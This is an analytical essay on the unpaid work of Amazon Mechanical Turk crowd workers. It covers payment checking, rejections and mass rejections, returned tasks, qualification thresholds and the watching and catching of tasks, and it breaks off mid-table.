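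A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch. If the mean for timeouts is 3.2 minutes instead of 32.3, the payments activities add up to 14.7. The published standard deviation for timeouts, 1.5 minutes, also supports this, because a mean can never be more than one standard deviation from the median. The median is 4.5 minutes, which is 27.8 away from 32.3 but 1.3 away from 3.2. This is still a guess. The figures for watching requesters' profiles break the same rule (mean 15.0, median 1.1, standard deviation 12.9), so the standard deviations may be unreliable.

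The 13-minute median is also odd. It implies that half the workers spent at least 13 minutes a day on payments. Since only 37 had timeouts, at least 13 others must have spent that long just looking at the dashboard and the earnings page, where the typical worker spent about three minutes. That is possible, because a few workers evidently checked far more than the rest, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

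The evidence therefore does not support the claim that payments were the most time-consuming kind of unpaid work. There is better evidence that nearly everyone checked their earnings, usually briefly, and that more than a third of the workers lost some work to a time limit within a single week. About as many workers checked their earnings as searched for tasks, with 97 opening the dashboard and 96 opening the main list of tasks.

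### Why workers check

Toxtli and colleagues assume that workers opened the dashboard to see whether requesters had paid them and whether they had reached the day's income target, but they did not ask workers why. The site's rules gave workers good reason to look.

If a requester made no decision within 30 days, the site approved the work automatically, but until then the worker could not count on the money. Approved rewards went into a balance, which Amazon transferred every 3, 7, 14 or 30 days, as the worker chose. Each transfer included only work approved at least a day earlier. In the worst case, a requester approved a task on day 30, the worker's 30-day transfer went out the same day without it, and the money followed on day 60. A worker with a prompt requester and a three-day schedule could have the money within a few days.

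Some platforms also set a minimum for withdrawals. On Connect, workers need a balance of at least $5 before they can transfer money to PayPal, according to CloudResearch's *How Do I Cash Out*. At the plugin study's median all-time wage of $2.83 an hour, earning $5 would take about an hour and three-quarters.

Amazon paid many workers outside the United States in its own gift cards. Workers it considered eligible could instead choose a transfer to an American bank account and then use another company to convert the money into local currency. In *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*, Chávez (2024) reports having received only gift card credit in almost ten years of working on the site from Venezuela. Chávez, who is also a member of Turkopticon, interviewed seven workers in seven countries, including Pakistan, Kenya and Brazil, who were or had been paid the same way. Because they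 could not pay rent with gift cards, workers looked for ways to turn them into money. They lost "a significant percentage of their wages" in doing so and found that it became almost a second job. Seven interviews cannot show how common this was, and Chávez does not put a number on the loss. The plugin study does not include the work of converting gift cards.

Workers paid in dollars can also lose part of their earnings when they convert them to local currency. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) draws on interviews in 2021 with Venezuelans who produced AI training data for three platforms. Two of the platforms paid through PayPal and the third through AirTM, a Mexican service with its own digital currency pegged to the dollar. To spend their earnings at home, workers had to exchange them for bolivars, often with local brokers and sometimes through a cryptocurrency. The intermediaries charged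 fees, and workers who held cryptocurrency risked a fall in its value. Three successive fees of 5%, for example, would leave a worker with about 86 cents of each dollar.

But being paid in dollars also made the work attractive. Venezuelan prices rose by 2,348% in 2021, and the minimum wage was below $20 a month. A worker who gave up part of each payment to fees could still end up with much more than someone paid in bolivars. The plugin study's wage figures are too high for anyone who paid such fees, because Toxtli and colleagues took earnings from the dashboard, before any conversion.

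Workers could also lose access to money they had already earned. Kauffman writes that Turkopticon dealt with problems such as account suspensions caused by faulty algorithms, and security rules that could ban people for sharing an internet address with someone else in their household. Toxtli and colleagues note that workers had nowhere to report technical faults that locked them out of their account and its balance.

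Arguing over a single payment was rarely worthwhile either. At the plugin study's median task-time wage of $3.76 an hour, a ten-cent task is worth about 96 seconds of work, so a worker who spent two minutes writing to the requester lost money even if the requester then paid. Replying could also be uneconomic for requesters. Berg and colleagues quote a large requester who told the researcher Lilly Irani that reading a worker's e-mail cost more than the worker's pay. A worker can therefore do little more than check the dashboard and avoid that requester in future.

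When Mechanical Turk closed, workers had to manage their payments one last time. Requesters had until 30 October 2026 to approve or reject the remaining work, after which the site approved it automatically, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Workers needed to have a payment method and a transfer schedule on file by the same date, but on 12 November Amazon extended this deadline to 30 November. Anyone who missed it has to contact customer service. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers had seen the banner announcing the closure, although Amazon sent a bulk e-mail two days after the news broke, urging everyone to update their payment details.

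### How often workers go unpaid

Surveys support the suspicion that pay may not arrive, but the percentages vary widely with the question asked. Toxtli and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew Research Center finding that 30% of gig workers had at some point not been paid for their work, and a 2015 Freelancers Union figure that 71% of American freelancers had struggled to collect payment. Neither survey was limited to crowd workers. In the ILO's 2015 and 2017 surveys of crowd workers, almost nine in ten respondents had had work rejected or been refused payment.

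Fairwork (2025), a research project in Oxford and Berlin that scores platforms on how they treat workers, surveyed 776 people in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025. They worked on 16 online platforms, including Mechanical Turk, Appen, Clickworker and Prolific. Of the respondents, 31.2% reported cases of non-payment, 38% reported late payment, and 10% called late payment a constant problem. Only 35% felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time, although 58% said this kind of work was their main source of income.

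The drop from nearly 90% to 31% does not show that payment has become more reliable. The ILO's figure includes rejections that the workers themselves thought fair, and Fairwork's respondents included translators and other freelancers who do fewer, larger jobs. The number of jobs matters a great deal when the question is whether something has *ever* happened. The median worker in the plugin study completed 185 tasks in a week. If each task had an independent 1% chance of going unpaid, the chance of at least one unpaid task in that week would be

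1 − 0.99¹⁸⁵ = 84%.

A freelancer with ten jobs and the same risk would have a 10% chance. None of these surveys shows how much money workers lost. Fairwork recruited a similar number of people from each global platform, so its percentages are not estimates for online workers as a whole.

Fairwork also looked for evidence that platforms had systems for paying workers on time and for all completed work. It found enough at seven of the 16, including Clickworker and Prolific, but not at Mechanical Turk, Microworkers, Appen or Remotasks. The platforms that fell short do not necessarily pay badly, but Fairwork could not establish that they met the standard. The seven that met it have clients deposit the money in escrow before work begins. This protects workers from clients who cannot or will not pay, but workers may still have to wait for the client to accept the work. More than half the platforms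 offered a way to appeal decisions, yet 40% of the workers surveyed did not know of any.

### Would a constant earnings display help?

Toxtli and colleagues suggest that designers try interfaces that keep workers informed of their current earnings, so that they don't have to keep checking. They add that constantly seeing the figure could cause stress. They did not test such a display and leave the best way to show earnings to future research.

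*Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (2024), a study of tools that gig workers could use to monitor their own work, offers a little evidence on the stress. Workers saw mock-ups that included their earnings and unpaid labour and highlighted times when pay fell below the minimum wage. One participant expected to "get depressed seeing how much unpaid work I do". This is one person's reaction to a mock-up that displayed unpaid time as well as earnings, so it shows that the worry is reasonable but not how common the effect would be.

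The possible gain is easier to estimate, and it is small. The median times spent viewing the dashboard and the earnings page add up to about 3.3 minutes a day. Even a display that eliminated all of this would save a typical worker time worth only about 16 cents a day at the median all-time wage. Workers who check constantly would save more, but a running total would probably also worry them most. The display would not help with timeouts.

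A better display of the balance would also leave most of the uncertainty in place, because a total of approved earnings does not show whether a requester will accept yesterday's work. A list of pending tasks, each with the date of its automatic approval, would be more useful, and a shorter approval period would be better still. Toxtli and colleagues suggest that workers who can rely on fair treatment would have less reason to keep checking. They compare the checking to what Uber drivers and passengers did after the company changed its pricing without explaining the new system, when they began comparing what the passenger had paid with what the driver had received. That kind of mistrust comes from how a company pays people, and a better display is unlikely to remove it.

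## Rejections, returned tasks and the work of qualifying

Workers on Mechanical Turk feared rejections far more than their number seems to justify. In the logs that Hara and colleagues collected, requesters rejected 6,306 of the 1,029,162 tasks with a known outcome, or 0.6%. Workers spent 240 hours on these tasks, 0.7% of their time on all tasks with a known outcome. At $1.77 an hour, the median wage by the interval method, those hours were worth about $425.

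The researchers knew the outcome of only 29.6% of the logged tasks, because their plugin checked workers' dashboards only occasionally and requesters took varying amounts of time to decide. The true rejection rate could be lower than 0.6% if requesters usually let the 30 days run out on work they were happy with, since most of the missing outcomes would then be approvals. It could be higher if they delayed decisions on work they meant to reject.

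The ILO survey by Berg and colleagues does not depend on dashboards. It asked workers with at least six months' experience what share of their work requesters had rejected:

| Platform, 2017 | Average share of work rejected |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, United States | 1% |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 2% |
| Prolific | 3% |
| Microworkers | 10% |
| CrowdFlower | 14% |
| Clickworker | 15% |

Rejections seem to have been rare on Mechanical Turk, though not on crowd work platforms in general. Workers on all the platforms disputed many of their rejections. Only 12% of respondents thought that all their rejections were justified, and half thought that only some were. Some rejections were automatic. A requester may give the same task to three workers and have software reject the answer that differs from the other two, even if it is correct.

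Rejections were rarest on Mechanical Turk, the platform that penalised them most. Requesters there commonly demanded an approval rate of at least 95%, whereas Microworkers barred people from jobs for 30 days if their success rate fell below 75%. Berg and colleagues think the rejection rates reflect these rules. Under a strict rule, workers have more reason to avoid any task they might fail, and those who collect many rejections find little work and probably leave.

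### What one rejection costs

A worker with *a* approved and *r* rejected tasks has an approval rate of *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*). To stay at or above a required rate *p*, the worker needs

*a* ≥ *r* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

approved tasks. With *p* = 99%, that is 99 approved tasks for every rejection. The table gives the hours at 41 seconds a task, the median for submitted tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs.

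| Required approval rate | Approved tasks per rejection | Approved tasks for 50 rejections | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 950 | 11 |
| 98% | 49 | 2,450 | 28 |
| 99% | 99 | 4,950 | 56 |

Submitted tasks took 117 seconds on average, nearly three times the median. At that pace, a worker would need about 160 hours to offset 50 rejections under a 99% approval requirement.

A 99% approval requirement allows one rejection in 100 tasks, so a worker with the average rejection rate of 0.6% had already used more than half of that allowance.

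How much a rejection hurts also depends on the worker's record. Suppose a requester rejects 50 tasks by a worker who has never had a rejection before:

| Tasks approved so far | Approval rate afterwards | Further approved tasks needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.7% | 4,850 |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 3,950 |
| 5,000 | 99.0% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 0 |

Workers quoted in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a study of how language researchers use MTurk, complain that requiring a 99% approval rate screens out new workers rather than bad ones.

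It is unclear how many tasks workers lost when their approval rate fell below 99%. According to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, most requesters require a 99% rate. But only 38% of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs had any approval-rate condition, and the researchers do not report how high it was. Those tasks paid a median of $2.30 an hour, compared with $2.54 for all tasks. The logs end in January 2017, and requesters may have become stricter afterwards. They had a reason to, because *Boomerang* (2019), a paper on reputation systems for crowd work, reports that approval rates were often above 97% whatever the quality of the work, so a requester who wanted to exclude anyone had to require a very high rate.

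The approval rate gives every task the same weight, so a rejected twenty-minute task lowers it as much as a rejected ten-second one. *Out the Window* (2019), a project to collect videos for training software to recognise activities in security footage, ran into this problem when it offered $5 for 15 to 20 minutes of work. The pay was far above the usual level, but the task was riskier for workers than a series of short, badly paid ones. The project received about 50 videos in the first week, and hundreds a week once reviewers on worker sites had confirmed that it was acting in good faith.

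Decent pay did not remove the fear of rejection. *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020) paid $12 an hour, and a participant still wrote to say that Mechanical Turk was their only income and "I can't afford a rejection".

Measurements of unpaid time therefore leave out most of what a worker loses from a rejection. Workers restore their approval rate by doing paid tasks, so this work does not raise the unpaid share of their time. They lose because they have to take whatever tasks are still open to them, at whatever those tasks pay.

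### Mass rejections

Careful workers can usually keep single rejections rare, but they have little protection when a requester rejects a whole batch. In the best-documented case, which began in August 2022, a requester called AI Insights posted more than 75,000 tasks, according to Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*. Amazon displayed the share of submitted work that each requester had approved, and for AI Insights it was 99%, so workers thought the tasks were safe. Many completed hundreds of them, and AI Insights then rejected all the work almost at once.

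Turkopticon's *Newsletter 27* (2023) attributes the rejections to an error in how the requester coded the tasks, and calls them a breach of Amazon's terms. Workers who wrote to AI Insights got no answer, and neither did many who wrote to Amazon. A requester could reverse a rejection only within 30 days of submission. That deadline passed without any change, according to Turkopticon's *Amazon, we need some answers*. More than 40 days after the rejections, a small group of workers reported on forums that theirs had disappeared. Other workers' rejections evidently stood, since the title of a later post by Kauffman, in *On the AI insights Issue*, quotes a reply that "we're not able to make any retroactive changes".

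By then the requester's own approval rate had fallen from 99% to 5%. The drop warned other workers, but it came too late for those who had relied on the 99% rate. By the arithmetic above, a worker with 300 rejected tasks would need 29,700 approved tasks to get back to 99%, or about 340 hours of work at the median pace.

Turkopticon's *Mass rejections are still very real* describes three outcomes for workers after a later case. Some had their rejections reversed, some saw the work disappear from their accounts, and others saw no change, all without explanation.

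These accounts come from an organisation that campaigns for workers, and they do not show how common mass rejections were, but researchers who post tasks have noticed them too. In *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*, Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) write that some requesters reject work en masse when they do not get the results they expect, which lowers the approval rate of good and bad workers alike. They suspected that incomplete instructions and low pay were partly to blame. They examined the language tasks on offer over a period and workers' forum posts about them, and found tasks with missing instructions and tasks that nobody could have done. This makes their suspicion plausible, but it does not show how many rejections such tasks caused.

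Turkopticon's petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections* asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker when a requester rejected everything, for example to ten a day. The worker would still lose the pay for all the rejected tasks. With that cap, the worker with 300 rejections would have needed 990 approved tasks instead of 29,700. The cap would also protect someone who had submitted 300 careless answers in a day, but that seems acceptable because the requester would not have to pay for those answers and could block the worker.

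### How workers avoid rejection

*Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of how workers respond to rejection. The researchers had 391 American workers comment on plain-English summaries of Amazon's participation agreement. Of the 1,092 comments, 437 dealt with rejection.

That share overstates how much rejection occupied workers, because two of the eight topics were about rejected work, and those two drew 303 of the 437 comments. The sample also leaned towards discontented workers. About 90% of participants rated their trust in Amazon at or below the middle of a five-point scale, and those with more trust tended to write less. The comments are better evidence of how workers respond to rejection than of how common each response is.

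Participants accepted that requesters should reject careless work, but they objected to losing pay for reasons they could not have foreseen. One participant entered the code shown at the end of a survey, and the requester rejected the work because the code was old. Another requester admitted in a message that they had not known how to use the site, but did not reverse the rejection.

McInnis and colleagues group the causes of rejection into seven risks, including faulty task design, unclear criteria and requesters who don't answer. Workers handled most of these risks by avoiding requesters who had rejected their work before or whom nobody had reviewed, and by preferring short tasks with concrete instructions, where they risked less time. When a task set a minimum length, one participant used a character counter and wrote 50 characters more than required.

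This caution takes time. One participant wrote that much of the work Turkers put in is "research into avoiding unfair rejections". The caution also harms honest requesters, because workers don't want to be the first to work for a new one. According to Turkopticon's *Newsletter 22* (2022), after the AI Insights case workers would do a couple of tasks for a requester and then wait for approval before doing more.

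Workers did much of their research on requesters through Turkopticon, which two doctoral students in computer science started as a browser plugin in 2008. Amazon rated workers but gave them no way to rate requesters. The plugin let workers score requesters on pay, fairness, speed of payment and communication, and showed the scores beside each requester's name in the list of tasks. One Mechanical Turk worker told the ILO's interviewers that without it "you end up with too much rejected work".

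When a programming mistake broke a task that McInnis and colleagues had posted as requesters, 36 workers e-mailed them within minutes and the researchers' Turkopticon ratings fell sharply. They withdrew the task and replied to everyone, and by the end of the day their ratings were higher than before the mistake.

Reviews of requesters could not protect every worker. Requesters could open a new account and leave a bad reputation behind, while workers could register only once. AI Insights had a good record until it rejected everything. In the ILO survey, 58% of workers across the five platforms did not know of any online forum or group where they could get advice.

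### Returned tasks

Returning a task is the safest way to avoid a rejection, but workers aren't paid for the time they have already spent on it. In Hara and colleagues' logs, workers returned 443,628 tasks, or 12.8%.

Hara and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why requesters rejected so little work. If workers had submitted every task they returned and requesters had rejected one in twenty of those, the rejection rate would have risen from 0.6% to about 1.2%, and the average worker would have fallen below a 99% approval requirement.

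Returned tasks took up 45,778 of the 143,981 logged hours, nearly a third. That figure is very uncertain because the plugin could not distinguish working on a task from only holding it. If a worker accepted ten tasks, completed seven in 20 minutes and returned the other three unopened, the logs would contain an hour of time on returned tasks, although the worker spent no time on them.

The median returned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean was 372 seconds, which suggests that a small number of very long tasks account for most of the hours. Workers had probably left some of these open in forgotten tabs. The researchers removed the longest submitted tasks from the data but not the longest returned ones. If every returned task had lasted 28 seconds, the total would have been about 3,500 hours instead of 45,778.

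When the researchers' own clustering method counts overlapping time only once, all tasks, submitted and returned, cover 98,427 hours. The submitted tasks add up to 98,202 hours, so they cannot cover more than that. Workers therefore spent at least 225 hours, and at most the full 45,778 hours, holding only tasks they later returned.

The plugin of Toxtli and colleagues is better suited to this question because it counted only active minutes. In one week, 92% of the workers returned at least one task, and returned tasks took a median of 4.2 minutes a day and a mean of 11.2. This is a modest loss for a typical worker compared with a median of 67 paid minutes. The estimate is probably somewhat low, though, because it leaves out time spent reading instructions, which many workers presumably do before returning a task.

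Toxtli and colleagues count returned tasks as "lack of guidance" on the reasoning that the description misled the worker. The table shows everything in that category:

| Activity | Workers who did it | Median minutes a day | Mean minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning tasks already started | 92% | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Sending messages to requesters | 51% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Previewing tasks | 66% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
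| Reading a task's details | 63% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Reading Amazon's help pages | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Returned tasks make up about three-quarters of the category's mean time. The label implies a reason for returning them, but the plugin did not record why workers gave up tasks. Workers may also return a task because the page is broken, the task is dull, or a better one has appeared. Toxtli and colleagues inspected the records of the workers who lost the most time this way and found that most seemed to start tasks to see whether they were worth doing. For these workers, returning tasks was part of searching for work, and clearer instructions might have shortened the search without ending it.

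*All Those Wasted Hours*, a 2019 paper by Han, Roitero and colleagues on abandoned tasks, also examines this loss. Accepting a task and letting it lapse was slightly more harmful than returning it, because Amazon recorded each worker's abandonment rate, and 2.4% of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs set a condition on that rate.

Some proposals to protect workers would turn rejections into returned tasks. One of McInnis and colleagues' participants suggested that a survey should stop as soon as someone fails an attention check, so that the worker can return it without damaging their approval rate. This would be an improvement, but the worker would still not be paid for the few minutes already spent.

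### Qualification labour

Requesters could also demand a minimum number of approved tasks. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, calls the work of reaching that number "qualification labour". About 19% of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs had such a requirement, and the median wage for those tasks was $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 for all tasks. If most requesters who pay well require a long record, a new worker must do a lot of badly paid work to qualify for their tasks.

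No public data show how many approved tasks requesters usually required, so Kummerfeld collected indirect evidence. The menu on Amazon's site offered 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. Four posts on Amazon's blog mentioned the requirement, three using 5,000 and one using 10,000. Three research papers reported a threshold of 1,000, and guides for survey researchers suggested 100, the point at which the approval rate took effect. Kummerfeld concludes that 5,000 or more was common. Workers knew this, and one forum advised newcomers to think about approval milestones rather than money for their first 1,000 tasks.

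Kummerfeld used workers' Reddit posts to estimate how long it takes to reach 5,000 approved tasks. The reported times ranged from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months. At an assumed 20 hours a week, the median comes to almost 200 hours, or 140 seconds per task. The paper's abstract describes the 2.25 months as "full time effort", which would mean about 390 hours at 40 hours a week, but the calculation in the text supports only the lower figure.

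The 200-hour figure is a rough estimate based on a handful of threads and a guess about weekly hours. At the mean of 117 seconds per submitted task in Hara and colleagues' logs, 5,000 tasks would take 162 hours, which is reasonably close. Kummerfeld warns that logged times may come mostly from experienced workers, who are faster than beginners.

Qualification labour, like the work of recovering from a rejection, is paid, so it does not count towards the unpaid share. But workers lose the difference between what they earn as beginners and what they could earn with a longer record. Kummerfeld cites a finding that 80% of the tasks open to new workers paid less than 10 cents. At 10 cents each, 5,000 tasks bring in $500, or about $2.57 an hour over 195 hours. At $4.14 an hour, the same hours would have earned roughly $300 more. Some workers may do better, as in one of the Reddit threads, where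 a worker boasts of making over $1,100 and getting 5,000 approvals in the first month.

Newcomers could not earn some qualifications, however much they worked. In the 2023 survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 55.9% of the American workers who answered called the Masters qualification unreasonable, more than any other filter, because Amazon had reportedly stopped granting it in 2019.

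An approval record also counted only on Mechanical Turk, so when the site closed, workers lost whatever access to better tasks their 5,000 approvals had given them.

### Does a long record predict good work?

Kummerfeld tested whether requesters need such a high threshold. The 15 groups of American workers in the test combined three ranges of approval rate (97–98%, 98–99% and 99–100%) with five ranges for the number of approved tasks, the highest being more than 5,000. Each group had about 15 workers for each of two language tasks.

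The harder task was coreference resolution, which means finding every expression in a text that refers to the same person or thing. Workers marked each mention of two given entities in a 244-word document. The task paid 60 cents for an estimated three minutes of work. Kummerfeld compared the answers with an existing expert-labelled version and counted a score of 80% or more as good. In the easier task, workers rated how positive or negative ten short texts were, for 80 cents and an estimated four minutes of work. Kummerfeld counted an average error below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 as good.

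Workers with an approval rate below 99% did consistently worse on both tasks. On coreference, fewer than a quarter of them reached 80%. Among workers above 99%, coreference scores rose with the number of approved tasks. On the sentiment task, the middle groups did worse than both the least and the most experienced. Kummerfeld concludes that requesters could lower the threshold from 5,000 to 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality, and that the effect of going lower depends on the task.

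By the estimate above, this would halve qualification labour to about 100 hours, but the evidence for it is thin. Each group had 15 workers. If 65% of all such workers would do well, the share in a sample that small could easily be anywhere from 40% to 90%, so a moderate difference between the groups just above and just below 5,000 would be hard to detect. Kummerfeld therefore advises requesters to run a small trial for their own task instead of adopting 2,500 as a rule.

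Some workers consider a 99% approval requirement unfair, but the result on approval rates gives requesters a good reason to keep it. Kummerfeld acknowledges that the finding may encourage stricter requirements and so make workers more vulnerable to unfair rejections. Workers above 99% may do better work on average, but the requirement can still be unfair because it also excludes some good workers whose work a single requester rejected en masse.

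The study also produced unpaid work. While 216 workers completed the coreference task, 657 opened it and returned it, about three for every worker who was paid. Some had done nothing on the page, while others had already marked part of the text, correctly or not. More workers returned the task in the groups that scored well, so Kummerfeld thinks people who doubted they could do it were dropping out. If each of the 657 spent 28 seconds, the median in Hara and colleagues' logs, they spent about five unpaid hours in total, compared with an estimated eleven paid hours for those who finished. Only 30 workers returned the sentiment task, which was familiar and easy to understand.

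Requesters can also choose workers by putting screening questions at the start of a task, but everyone who fails them goes unpaid. If requesters instead discard the weakest answers afterwards, or collect several answers to each question, they pay for the extra answers themselves. Kummerfeld prefers a short paid task that almost anyone may take, after which the requester invites those who did well to do the rest. This limits the unpaid work to finding and reading the first task, and lets a newcomer with 50 approved tasks compete with someone who has 5,000.

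## Hypervigilance: watching and waiting for tasks

A long approval record gave Mechanical Turk workers access to better-paid tasks, but they still had to claim them before other workers did. The site did not assign work, nobody knew when a requester would post the next good task, and there were more workers than good tasks, so people who wanted them had to keep watching. Researchers call this hypervigilance. Psychologists use the same word for a symptom of anxiety and trauma, but in crowd work it describes only the behaviour and does not imply that it harms workers.

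Lascău, Brumby and colleagues (2024), in *Sometimes It's Like Putting the Track in Front of the Rushing Train*, describe the same situation as being "on call". They define on-call time as the time workers spend waiting and searching for tasks, often without pay and without knowing how long it will take. They name seven platforms that worked this way, including Clickworker, Microworkers and Microsoft's UHRS, so the problem was not limited to Mechanical Turk.

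Requesters benefit from this waiting. Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk as a "global, on-demand, 24x7 workforce", which is only possible if enough people are waiting when a requester posts a task. *Crowdworkers’ temporal flexibility is being traded for the convenience of requesters* (Lascău, Gould and colleagues, 2022) lists 19 platform features that shift flexibility from workers to requesters. It compares nine platforms open to American workers and finds that they strongly favoured requesters by making working hours hard to predict and restricting paid time.

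### When waiting pays

Workers had a financial reason to wait, because pay varied so much between tasks. For *Flexibility in the Gig Economy*, Lehdonvirta interviewed ten American Mechanical Turk workers in 2012 and 2013. In this account, most tasks paid perhaps $1 to $2 an hour, and a small fraction paid as much as $10 to $20. The well-paid tasks appeared only occasionally and went quickly, so a worker could pass up modest but certain earnings for a chance at one of them.

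The gamble can be worth taking even when the wait is long. Suppose steady tasks pay *L* an hour, while a good task pays *H* an hour and takes *t* minutes. Waiting *w* minutes for the good task earns more than steady work if

*H* × *t* ÷ (*w* + *t*) > *L*, which means *w* < *t* × (*H* ÷ *L* − 1).

With *L* = $1.50, *H* = $15 and a ten-minute task, waiting for the better-paid task earns more than working at the lower rate as long as the wait is under 90 minutes. A worker who waits an hour earns $2.50 in 70 minutes, or $2.14 an hour, although 86% of the time is unpaid. Workers with a high share of unpaid time can therefore earn more per hour overall than those who work without interruption at the lower rate. But if waiting earns more, more people will wait, and each will wait longer, until the advantage is gone.

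Workers also could not know in advance how long a wait would be, and some waited longer than was good for them. One of Lehdonvirta's interviewees noticed that she was wasting half an hour at a time on searching. Another worker set a limit of 15 minutes. Scarcity explains why workers had to watch for tasks, but it does not explain all of the watching. Some people who did not need the money still struggled to stop, including a 40-year-old who worked longer than she intended "about 95 percent of the time". Lehdonvirta attributes this partly to the lack of the fixed hours and other structures that an ordinary workplace provides.

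### What the plugin counted

Toxtli and colleagues counted five activities as hypervigilance. Workers checked requesters' profiles for new tasks, searched the task list with or without filters, and reviewed the tasks they had accepted to remove bad ones. They also checked their own qualifications to see whether new tasks had become available to them.

| Activity | Workers who did it | Median minutes a day | Mean minutes a day |
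|---|---|---|---|
| Watching requesters' profiles | 69% | 1.1 | 15.0 |
| Searching the list without filters | 96% | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Managing the queue | 93% | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Searching with filters | 46% | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Checking their own qualifications | 27% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The mean time in this category was 28 minutes, far above the median of 11. More than half of that mean came from watching requesters' profiles, though the typical worker spent only a minute doing so. The workers who spent the most time watching profiles, again those above the 95th percentile, opened several requesters' profile pages and cycled through them, apparently looking for new tasks.

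That group had at most five people, who cannot explain the whole gap. If the other 95 workers had averaged 11 minutes, those five would each have had to watch for nearly six hours a day, but the longest unpaid day in the study was 5 hours and 31 minutes. So some of the other workers probably spent much longer than 11 minutes, though perhaps not hours.

The plugin counted only active minutes, so it recorded nothing while a worker watched television and waited for an alarm to signal new tasks. Its figures therefore measure time spent searching better than time spent waiting.

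### Planned and actual working days

Lascău and colleagues used diaries to measure both. They recruited 19 people in the United States who earned more than half their income from crowd work, with an average of 90%. The researchers don't name the platform, but the pages and buttons they describe match Mechanical Turk's. The paper appeared in 2024, but its ethics approval number suggests the research began around 2017 or 2018.

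Each participant first marked on a grid when they planned to work over the next seven days. The following day, they wrote down what they were doing every ten minutes for 24 hours. One of the 19 did no crowd work that day, so the table shows averages for the other 18.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the working day | 8:06 | 8:21 |
| End of the working day | 18:23 | 19:00 |
| Time worked | 8 h 17 min | 6 h 13 min |
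| Separate periods of work | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Length of each period | 3 h 22 min | 1 h 24 min |

Participants started and stopped at roughly the times they had planned, and the differences were not significant. But they worked two hours less than planned, in twice as many periods, and spent almost 4½ hours between start and finish not working, instead of the planned 2. One participant planned to work from 8:30 to 13:00 and from 14:00 to 17:30, but worked a total of 6 hours and 10 minutes over five periods, one of them only ten minutes long.

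Of the 6 hours and 13 minutes worked, participants spent an average of 1 hour and 23 minutes, or 22%, waiting and searching. The other 4 hours and 50 minutes, which included the paid tasks, made up 58% of the time they had set aside. The paper gives a standard deviation of 3 hours and 30 minutes for the waiting and searching, but with that average and only 18 people, at least one of them would have had to wait and search for nearly ten hours that day. The figure is probably a misprint, so it is unclear how much this time varied between participants.

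Lascău and colleagues attribute the lost two hours to a shortage of suitable tasks. This is plausible, since the participants depended on the income and had kept the time free. However, the diaries don't show why people stopped working, and household interruptions would also break up a day. People in many jobs plan to do more than they manage, and the study had no comparison group, such as freelancers with a steady supply of work. Each participant recorded only one day, so the average shortfall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 minutes to 3½ hours.

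Lehdonvirta's interviewees reported the opposite problem, that they often worked longer than planned. Both accounts may be accurate, because someone who sits down at 8:21 and gets up at 19:00 might well remember a long working day even if a diary shows little more than six hours of work.

### Scripts that catch tasks

Most serious workers used software to watch the task list. For *The Perpetual Work Life of Crowdworkers*, Williams, Mark and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 people who had worked at least 35 hours a week on Mechanical Turk for six months or more. All of them used both scrapers and catchers. A scraper searches the list and shows extra information about each task, such as how reliable the requester is. The worker gives a catcher the identification numbers of the tasks they want, and it sends the site a series of carefully timed requests. When another worker returns one of those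 tasks, the catcher accepts it and adds it to the queue.

Six of the 21 also used auto-accepters, which need no list and take any task that meets a condition the worker has set, such as a minimum reward. Both catchers and auto-accepters sound an alert when they find a task, and workers could choose different sounds for different kinds of task, such as a car horn for one about to expire.

Workers wrote most of these tools themselves and kept some of the best ones private. A survey in the proceedings of the CSCW 2021 workshop on biases in crowdsourced data suggests that the range of tools had grown greatly in the preceding years and that newer ones focused more on pay.

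The tools let a worker do ordinary tasks while waiting for a good one. In the example above, the worker would earn $1.50 an hour during the wait and still get the $2.50 task at the end. One of Lehdonvirta's interviewees said that alerts as much as doubled the income from the site, and another said that without them "you are chained to the computer". But none of these studies measured how much time the tools save. Tool users in the plugin study had almost the same unpaid share as other workers, so tools may not reduce the unpaid time per paid hour, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

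Lehdonvirta argues that the tools also cannot make the market less competitive. An alert gives a worker an advantage only over people who don't have one, and if everyone has one, the tasks just get taken faster. Some workers evidently understood this, since they treated their scripts as trade secrets.

The tools also created work. A worker's queue held up to 25 tasks, and when it was full, the catcher could not add a better one. All 21 of Williams and colleagues' interviewees remembered times when their software had accepted far too many tasks at once. They then had to stop what they were doing and decide which tasks to keep, based on each one's pay, time limit and effort. One said this could take several minutes. Another compared a catcher to a bad manager who does not know how much work the employee already has.

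Some interruptions were welcome. Interviewees said switching to a different task could relieve the monotony of a large batch, and they did short tasks while waiting for a slow partner in a chat experiment. But several thought working on two or three tasks at once made their work worse.

### Quiet spells and rushes

To see how waiting and rushing alternate, Lascău and colleagues asked 12 American workers, a different group from those who had kept diaries, to record their screens for 90 minutes while they worked. Nine of the 12 had completed more than 10,000 tasks. The researchers marked every stretch of waiting, searching or working, and sent the participants questions about some of the clips, which six answered.

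The researchers divided the recordings by the number of tasks the worker had in the queue:

| | Low intensity | Moderate intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
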